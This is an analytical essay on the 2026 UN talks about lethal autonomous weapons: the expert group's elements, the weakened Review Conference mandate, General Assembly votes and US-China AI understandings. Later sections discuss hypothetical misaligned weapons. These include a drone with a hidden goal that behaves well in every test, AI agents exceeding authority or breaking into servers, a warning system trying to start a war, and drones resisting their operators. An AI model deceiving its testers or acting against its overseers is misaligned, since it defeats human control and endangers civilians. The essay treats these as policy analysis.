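In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. They consist of:

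- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- a statement that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement for enough control and human judgement to comply with the law, and an account of how people exercise them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and its expected effects in different circumstances
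- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The working description of an autonomous weapon changed during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described it as a "functionally integrated" set of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch put his understanding of it on record in a session that the UN also transcribed automatically. He said the description is based on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's intended purpose or main function.

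A capability test makes it harder for manufacturers to avoid the rules by relabelling their products. STM responded to the UN report on Libya by saying that an operator picks the Kargu-2's targets. Under this test, the rules would still cover the drone if it could also pick targets itself.

The description excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined. Such a group could be a particular formation, to use in den Bosch's example. If people set only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the description still applies. The Pentagon's directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in almost the same way.

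A weapon that meets the description isn't necessarily illegal. The prohibitions come from existing law, which the expert group had already applied to these weapons in its 2023 report. States must not use one that causes unnecessary suffering, is indiscriminate by nature, or otherwise cannot be used in line with humanitarian law. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a particular military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The 2023 report also said states should, when necessary, limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train the operators.

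Delegations disagreed more about the duties of human control. At the March session, the US delegation reportedly proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). In September, both In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". That word order may be the compromise, since "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

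Türkiye accepted the report but recorded its view that the paragraphs saying "must" only restate each state's existing obligations, and that nobody has to control a weapon directly at every moment. The text also allows autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is harmless for a drone that dodges missiles, but the instrument's drafters should make clear that self-protection doesn't include resisting the drone's operators.

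Austria was less satisfied, telling the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for negotiating a protocol.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which members hold about every five years, opened on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers that disrupted the first day. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* had reported beforehand that Russia was using procedural objections to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. The conference never formally reviewed the convention.

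The most detailed account of the final days is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He clearly favours a treaty, but his record of the wording is useful:

| Time | Proposed task for the next two years |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
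| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Earlier that week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the delegates in a video message for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The delegates removed almost exactly those words.

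Under the final mandate, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak). The experts can therefore still discuss prohibitions, even though their mandate does not use the word.

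The states that wanted a treaty may have lost less in practice than it appears. Even if the conference had agreed to "negotiate a protocol", any state, including Russia, could have blocked the result in 2028. A stronger mandate would, however, have made blocking a treaty more embarrassing and prevented two more years of argument about whether to have one.

### Who wanted what

In early October, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. It got less time than it had asked for, and a text that might still become binding. Løvold treats the United States and Russia as joint obstructors. But in a report by The Guardian, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats said that Russia had acted in bad faith, whereas the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts could be right, because a delegation can work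 hard for consensus on a weak text.

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It held that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they may even reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to control its own. At the conference, its head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

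**Israel** also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

A clear majority of states wanted a treaty, but counts differ. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. After the conference, it reported that more than 95 states had supported a treaty there, while The Guardian reported more than 100. The position of some large European states is unclear. The Guardian described European and NATO states as supporting or open to a new protocol, but also listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that argued for a non-binding agreement. These three may prefer a non-binding text but be willing to accept a protocol if others want one.

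The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars. A school that soldiers have occupied can become a lawful target because of how they use it, but the proposal would not allow an autonomous weapon to make that judgement.

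According to Excélsior, Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's arms unit, called regulation urgent, citing advances in AI that have shown agents can exceed their authority. The worry is reasonable, but it comes from the AI-agency model, and the Red Cross designed its proposals for weapons that people launch.

### The vote in New York

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution on 29 October that calls for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Every UN member has a seat on the committee, and a resolution needs only a majority to pass. The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

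| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The older figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolutions had different texts, so the table doesn't measure a trend precisely, but support has been broad for three years without much change. Such resolutions aren't binding, which makes them easy to support. That may be why 163 states voted for negotiations in New York but only about 100 pressed for a treaty in Geneva, although the convention also has fewer members than the UN.

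China's abstention fits its position, which the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described to Excélsior as calculated ambiguity. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which leaves it free to decide when that is.

Campaigners now want to move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where Russia would have one vote and no veto. Several of the states that use these weapons most would probably not join a treaty made there. The treaty could still affect them indirectly, for example if their allies refused to buy the weapons or allow them through their territory. But without those states, it would do little to reduce the fear of falling behind a rival, which drives much of the demand.

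### Would a ban on unpredictable weapons cover a misaligned one?

A weapon with the wrong goal may or may not behave unpredictably. The table applies the Red Cross's proposed ban to several hypothetical weapons, all of them drones.

| Weapon | What testers see | Would the ban apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confuses buses with trucks in fog | More errors when visibility is poor | Yes, if the errors are serious and the tests include fog |
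| Has learned to attack all traffic | Perfect results on ranges where every vehicle is hostile | Yes, but only a test with civilian vehicles would show it |
| Has a hidden goal and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue it | Perfect results in every test | Probably not, if officials rely on test results |
| Obeys a commander who wants to kill civilians | Perfect results in every test | No |

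If officials ranked weapons by how consistently they behaved in trials, a system with a hidden goal might score higher than one with no hidden goal but a mediocre camera. Testers would also find no fault in a drone that would carry out a massacre on a criminal's orders. Other laws already forbid such a massacre, but the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people would help more, because it would deny a would-be dictator some of the machines that could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

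What the ban covers also depends on what people must understand about a weapon. A long record of good behaviour could be enough if they need only predict its effects. But if they must be able to explain why it acts as it does, no weapon controlled by a large neural network would pass at present, even a harmless one. This second reading would cover misaligned weapons, but armies would strongly resist it because they already use neural networks to recognise targets. In den Bosch's summary refers to understanding a weapon's "use and anticipated effects", which is closer to the first reading.

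Limits on time, area and scale are more promising, because they can work without anyone knowing the software's goal. Suppose a drone carries one explosive charge and enough battery for twenty minutes at 100 km/h. Whatever its goal, it cannot hit anything more than about 33 kilometres away, and it can attack only once. A separate circuit that cuts the motor at a boundary would reduce the area further, if the targeting software could not alter it. A designer might add these limits because of jamming or faulty maps, but they would also contain a drone with its own goal. The limits weaken as the number of drones grows, since a thousand drones could attack a thousand times.

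International inspection for hidden goals would be much harder to arrange. Inspectors would need to know how a developer trained the system and which behavior was rewarded in training, and they would probably want to test the model themselves. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Other arms-producing states have the same interest in secrecy.

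### Agents that are not weapons

The description would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, because it requires a weapon and they had only computers and stolen passwords. There was also no armed conflict, so most of humanitarian law did not apply.

A military planning agent is a harder case. An agent in a data centre might select a vehicle and send its coordinates straight to a drone, which attacks. The December draft's phrase "functionally integrated" suggests that the agent and the drone could together count as one autonomous weapon, even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. A rule about single machines would not cover this arrangement.

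If an officer has to approve the target first, the answer changes, because the weapon no longer selects the target by itself, at least formally. For a group of targets, as In den Bosch understood it, the people involved must have determined the group "themselves". It is unclear whether they have done so if an agent proposed the group and an officer approved it after twenty seconds. Holbrook's experiments suggest that such an approval can mean very little. The drafters could address this by requiring that officers have an independent source of information and enough time to use it.

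*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) made a broader version of this complaint, warning that a focus on autonomous weapons could lead governments to overlook decision-support systems, whose use may greatly increase civilian deaths even though people remain in charge. The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) similarly thought that states might be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with broader discussions of military AI. Those discussions take place separately, in the UN and at a series of summits on responsible military AI, and so far they have produced principles more than obligations.

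Negotiators have a good reason to leave planning software and civilian AI models out of a treaty on autonomous weapons. After more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have only just agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. Adding the software and models would require the cooperation of companies and ministries that have never taken part, and would give any state that wanted to delay many more things to object to. Rules for AI agents probably belong in another agreement, but no binding one exists yet.

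### The United States and China

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, with no inspections and no definition of control. In principle, it ruled out a machine that launches nuclear weapons without human authorization, whether because of a software fault or the machine's own goal.

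The statement covered only the decision itself. An AI system could still interpret radar data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response. If the system was wrong about an attack, or was trying to start a war, a president with ten minutes to decide could follow its advice and start a nuclear war without breaking the promise made in Lima. A better agreement would also cover the warning systems, for instance by requiring that some of the evidence reach the president without passing through an AI model. But neither country would easily let the other check this, because warning systems are among their most closely guarded secrets.

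According to the UN, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025, by 118 votes to 9. The autonomous weapons resolution that autumn received 156 votes in favor, which suggests that nuclear command is a more divisive subject.

The second understanding followed a summit between Xi and President Donald Trump in September 2026. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The difference in names may matter, since a dialogue about superintelligence would naturally include loss of control, whereas one about AI could focus on chips and trade. As announced, the arrangement commits the two governments to talk but does not limit what either may build or deploy.

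The next exchange was due by November. Xi and Trump met again during the week of the Geneva conference, and The Guardian reported that, according to the United States, they discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. That subject belongs to the human-operator model, and the discussion is not evidence that anyone has used the incident channel.

The channel could still be valuable, and the players in RAND's exercise wanted one like it to Beijing. It would let a government ask whether the other side had ordered an attack, but a government that had ordered one would also blame a rogue AI.

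Suppose that after an attack, American officials think there is a 30% chance that China lost control of an AI and a 70% chance that it ordered the attack. Beijing says it lost control. If an innocent government would always say this and a guilty one would say it 90% of the time, the officials should raise their estimate that China lost control only from 30% to about 32%. Now suppose Beijing also sends the AI's instructions and logs, and a guilty government could produce convincing forgeries only 20% of the time. The estimate then rises to about 70%. For this to work in a crisis, the two governments would have to agree in advance which records to keep and exchange, and find a way to do so without revealing how their systems work.
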